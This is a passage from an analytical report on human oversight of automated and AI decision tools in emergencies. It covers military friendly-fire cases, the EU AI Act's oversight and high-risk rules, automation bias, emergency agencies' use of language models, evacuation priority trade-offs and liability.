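The Army chose its default because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Patriot had also earned a good reputation in the Gulf War of 1991. But during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed three people in all, in coalition aircraft that the system had misidentified. In some of the incidents, the system was waiting for approval and an operator confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target, so having a human in the loop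 did not prevent those attacks. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board attributed the incidents to a series of human and machine failures, including problems with Patriot's displays and software and with the way the Army operated it.

The Navy's preference for human judgement did not prevent a worse disaster in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft and, according to Kahn and colleagues, had also shown that it was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark a year earlier. This looks like algorithm aversion, but the crew may never have taken in the correct reading. If so, telling them to trust AEGIS more would have helped only if it had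 also made them recheck the display.

The comparison shows that an organisation can push its staff to rely more or less on a machine, but not which policy is safer. To judge that, researchers would need to know how often each system had been used and how often it had been right. The evidence about the Navy's training is also indirect, because the manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the shooting. The manual's scepticism was also one-sided, because sailors had to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and it did not return the correct identification signal.

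The river town faces a similar choice of default. If the software sends a flood warning unless the duty officer cancels it, an inattentive officer will let false alarms through. If the software waits for approval, the same inattention means nobody receives a warning. The town can decide in advance which mistake would do less harm, but the officer still has to be attentive under either default.

An organisation also has to tell staff when the software changes. Boeing's design philosophy gave pilots the final say over the aircraft, but the company added software to the 737 Max without adequately explaining it to them. Two crashes linked to that software killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An overnight update that changed what a green light meant on the flood display could cause a smaller version of this problem.

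### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main safety requirements to systems it classifies as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. In the river town, the software company would be the provider and the municipality would be the deployer.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* states what the people assigned to this job must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

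- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system and stop it, with measures that match its "level of autonomy", which implies that some autonomy is lawful. SAPEA reads the article as an explicit ban on high-risk systems with no human in or on the loop, and concludes that it rules out fully autonomous decisions even in a disaster, but the article contains no such explicit ban. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, it does require two people to confirm the result before anyone acts on it. That special rule would make little sense if every high-risk decision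 needed a person's approval.

SAPEA is right about a system that runs with nobody watching, since it would lack effective human oversight. But a dispatch system that acts within set limits could comply if a trained person monitors it and can follow what it is doing and step in soon enough.

### Which crisis tools count as high-risk

Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. As SAPEA sets out, point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, or triages emergency patients. The list doesn't mention crisis management as a whole.

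In May 2026 the Commission published the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to help providers and authorities apply these categories. The European Commission gives these examples for point 5(d):

| What the tool does | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts emergency calls by urgency | High-risk | It classifies calls and sets priorities |
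| Listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk | It helps to classify the call |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and recommends where to send crews | High-risk | It has a decisive role in dispatch |
| Identifies areas likely to flood | Outside point 5(d) | It has no link to dispatch |
| Transcribes calls and picks out keywords | Outside point 5(d) | It does not evaluate the call |
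| Shows a commander where casualties are and their body temperature | Exempt | It only organises existing facts |

The cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen would be high-risk under this reading, even though the dispatcher made every decision. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that, under the draft, involving a person does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The Commission had not adopted the final guidelines by 20 November 2026, so the classifications could still change.

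A general situation-awareness tool can fall outside the high-risk rules because it has nothing to do with calls, dispatch or triage, like the flood forecast. Article 6(3) also exempts a tool that is used in that work but performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The commander's casualty display is exempt on this ground because it does not rank the patients.

By this logic, the river town's software could be high-risk when it recommends where to send two rescue boats, but not when it recommends that 4,000 residents wait another hour, because moving residents is not dispatching an emergency service. The software might still be high-risk for another reason, such as being a safety component of critical infrastructure. An ordinary chatbot does not become high-risk just because an emergency manager consults it.

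SAPEA assumed that a company analysing satellite and sensor data for early warning and damage assessment, as one did during the 2021 German floods, would now have to meet the high-risk requirements. The Commission's examples suggest it would only have to if the analysis also steers dispatch.

Some evidence supports drawing the line between describing and recommending, since biased descriptions distorted decisions about mental-health emergencies much less than biased recommendations did. But a display can mislead a commander without ranking anything, for example by leaving out a street where nobody can phone for help. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) identifies a further problem with Article 6(3). Some of its exemptions assume that a person will properly review the software's output, which automation bias makes less likely. Providers assess for themselves whether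 their software is exempt, and if it is, the duty to warn users about automation bias no longer applies.

The Act also exempts AI used for military, defence or national security purposes. It normally covers civil protection, but SAPEA warns that a government might handle a terrorist attack or a chemical incident under a national security mandate. Triage software that the Act covers after a train crash could then be exempt after a bombing, although the patients would need equally reliable triage.

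### When the duties begin

The EU postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including emergency calls, dispatch and triage. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

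According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A public ambulance service that installs dispatch software in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the rules apply.

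One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A system that conforms to these standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The Omnibus also softened a duty that covers all AI systems. Providers and deployers must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee a particular level of understanding. An agency could comply by running a course without checking whether staff had learned to spot a wrong recommendation.

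### Whether people can comply with a duty to be aware

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires providers to enable people to "remain aware" of automation bias, but does not expressly require anyone to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a paragraph in the manual is not enough to comply, because the article requires effective oversight and a notice that changes nobody's behaviour is not effective.

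Their main objection is that the duty falls on the wrong organisation, or at least on only one of the two that matter. The software company controls the screen and the instructions, but the municipality controls the workload, the training and the length of the night shift, which can also cause automation bias. Article 26 does require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should include awareness of automation bias, but the article doesn't mention it, so a court might disagree.

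A breach would be difficult to prove, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision rarely shows that someone was biased. Suppose a careful officer accepts a wrong recommendation 20% of the time and a biased one does so 60% of the time. If an inquiry starts by treating the two as equally likely, one accepted error raises the chance that the officer was biased only to 75%. If the officer had also accepted four out of five planted errors in exercises, those results alone would raise the chance from 50% to about 98%.

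Few inquiries would have such results. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review working conditions, for instance by checking when people approved recommendations. Even the experts may not be able to tell what the right decision would have been, because the outcome of an evacuation is often ambiguous.

The duty could also make people too reluctant to trust correct advice. A provider that fears a fine for automation bias has a reason to fill the screen with warnings that the system may be wrong, and it bears none of the consequences when a dispatcher ignores a correct alert. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they preferred human mistakes to a loss of human control. That preference is easier to defend for a decision about welfare benefits than for a cardiac arrest, where rejecting good advice can be fatal within minutes.

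Psychological evidence suggests that awareness of automation bias can help but is not enough on its own. Warnings and training have reduced some errors but not others. A person who knows about the bias may still have no reason to check a display that looks normal.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI and cover biases other than automation bias. Ideally, they would have each oversight arrangement tested for automation bias, but they doubt that regulators would impose the cost on every high-risk system. For emergency services, the cost might be modest because exercises with planted errors would serve as the test. The results would be more useful than a signed statement that staff are aware of the bias.

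### What emergency agencies do now

On 4 August 2026 the Markle Foundation (2026) released reports from AIDE, an American initiative on AI for disasters that it leads with Aspen Digital and the research organisation RAND. AIDE's *AI for Disasters and Emergencies* (2026) counts 1,179 AI products from 717 companies, covering 45 emergency management tasks. But RAND's report, *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), still lists as a critical research question whether language models can effectively support such tasks. Agencies are therefore choosing among these products without good evidence that the ones based on language models work.

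*Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026), a report for Aspen Digital, draws on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations. Emergency managers most often named situation awareness as their greatest difficulty, and participants saw the most valuable uses for AI there too. Some already use language models to summarise information, translate, and draft incident plans and exercises. One state official reported cutting the time needed to prepare a request for federal disaster aid from several days to hours. The participants were not a representative sample, so their accounts show how agencies use AI but not how common these uses are.

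Rules vary between agencies. Some participants use a language model their organisation has approved, while others, or their staff, use personal accounts. Those who use models unofficially said they enter only public information. In organisations without an approved model, managers worried that less experienced staff would miss errors and base recommendations on them. Banning the models doesn't remove that danger if people use them anyway. The chatbot graphic published after Hurricane Isaias shows how an error can reach the public.

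Greenberg and Anderson advise agencies to issue an AI policy, even a provisional one, to make the chief executive or a deputy responsible for oversight, and to have a person validate AI output before anyone acts on it. Public officials should remain accountable for the decisions. One jurisdiction follows a "trust but verify" rule, under which an experienced planner checks a language model's assessment of the jurisdiction's plans.

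Many agencies could not copy this, because more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. One participant, the only emergency manager in his jurisdiction, has a language model do research at night for the plans he works on during the day. If he misses an error, no colleague will catch it. Agencies this small may find it more realistic to share a reviewer with neighbouring towns than to follow a policy that relies on a second employee.

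AIDE plans a summit, an education programme, a playbook, pilot projects, more research and an alliance of organisations. The pilots will be most useful if they record wrong decisions as well as hours saved.

In Europe, SAPEA found in December 2025 that many crisis tools did not yet meet the AI Act's standards for high-risk systems. Most had not undergone the conformity assessment required before a high-risk system goes on the market, and agencies had not consistently tested human oversight under stress. SAPEA suggested a compliance toolkit for crisis AI and AI training for crisis staff. The Commission's draft guidelines have since clarified which tools the rules cover, but this does not replace testing or training. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* says the Act does not ban emergency call centres' AI systems, but the centres will have to review some of their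 practices.

### Whom to evacuate first

Better software can't settle what an evacuation should achieve. Suppose that one bus is left and the road will flood in an hour. The bus can make several quick trips and move 100 residents who can walk, or make one slow trip with ten care-home residents in wheelchairs. If they stay, 1% of the residents who can walk and 30% of those in wheelchairs will die. The survivors would live for another 40 and five years on average. These invented figures give a different answer depending on the goal:

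| Goal | 100 residents who can walk | 10 residents in wheelchairs | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the most people | 100 people | 10 people | Those who can walk |
| Prevent the most deaths | 1 death | 3 deaths | Those in wheelchairs |
| Save the most years of life | 40 years | 15 years | Those who can walk |

The software can calculate every row correctly, but no forecast can show which row to use.

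SAPEA argues that people should keep making the decisions that involve conflicts between values such as dignity and fairness. These values are hard to turn into numbers, and AI cannot take part in the democratic debate that settles conflicts between them. SAPEA also questions whether AI has any mandate to make such decisions or even to support them. It warns of moral deskilling, in which leaders who routinely hand over hard choices may become worse at making them, much as pilots lose flying skills.

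People already make these trade-offs, often without stating them. A tired manager might send the bus to whoever phoned most insistently, and the manager on the next shift might choose differently. In the online experiment on framing, crisis experts' choices also depended on whether the researchers described the results as lives saved or lives lost. An elected council could debate the trade-offs in the table months before a flood and publish its choice. Software that applied this choice would arguably have a stronger democratic mandate than one official deciding alone at night.

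SAPEA accepts part of this argument. It wants authorities to decide the thresholds for action and the principles for setting priorities before a crisis, whatever tool they later use. It cites the trial after the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which showed the legal danger of confusing an uncertain forecast with a rule for making decisions. If a forecast gives a 5% chance of levee failure, someone with authority should already have decided whether that is enough to move a care home's residents.

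The remaining disagreement is about whether software may apply a rule that people have chosen. The reply makes a strong case for written rules but a weaker one for applying them automatically, because no council can foresee every case. For example, the bus might pass a house where someone depends on an oxygen machine that has just lost power. A person should be able to depart from the rule and record why. The council's mandate also covers only the rule it debated, not a default priority that a software company set and nobody in the town has seen.

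### Who answers for a decision made in seconds

Holding officials accountable for every decision they approve is fair only if they had a real chance to decide. Suppose an agency gives dispatchers ten seconds for each recommendation, but a proper check takes 50 seconds. They can check at most one in five. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and nothing distinguishes them from the others, the agency's time limit will cause about 40 of them to go through unchecked, however careful the dispatchers are.

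Organisations may nevertheless blame the people who use a system for its faults. In Britain, the Post Office's faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran its local branches. Kahn and colleagues report that those in charge preferred to believe that hundreds of them were thieves, despite substantial evidence that the system was at fault. The system did not use AI, but an organisation could make the same mistake with any software it believes to be infallible.

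EU privacy law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if it is decisive in the lender's choice, even if a person formally decides on the loan. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that complying with the AI Act's oversight rules therefore does not prove that a human made the decision. The ruling concerned personal data, so it could matter for deciding which survivors receive aid, but perhaps not for evacuating a whole district.

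The AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers, but it does not settle who pays damages or faces prosecution after a failed evacuation. It would be reasonable to divide liability according to what each party could control. The duty officer should be responsible for ignoring a patrol's report they had already received. The head of the agency should be responsible for the staffing, the default setting and the lack of exercises, and the software company for a fault it knew about but did not disclose.

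To apply that division, an inquiry needs to know what was on the screen, which version of the plan the software used, and how long the officer had to check the software's advice before approving it. If the log shows that the officer had 10 seconds for a check that takes 50, the inquiry should also question whoever decided that 10 seconds was enough.
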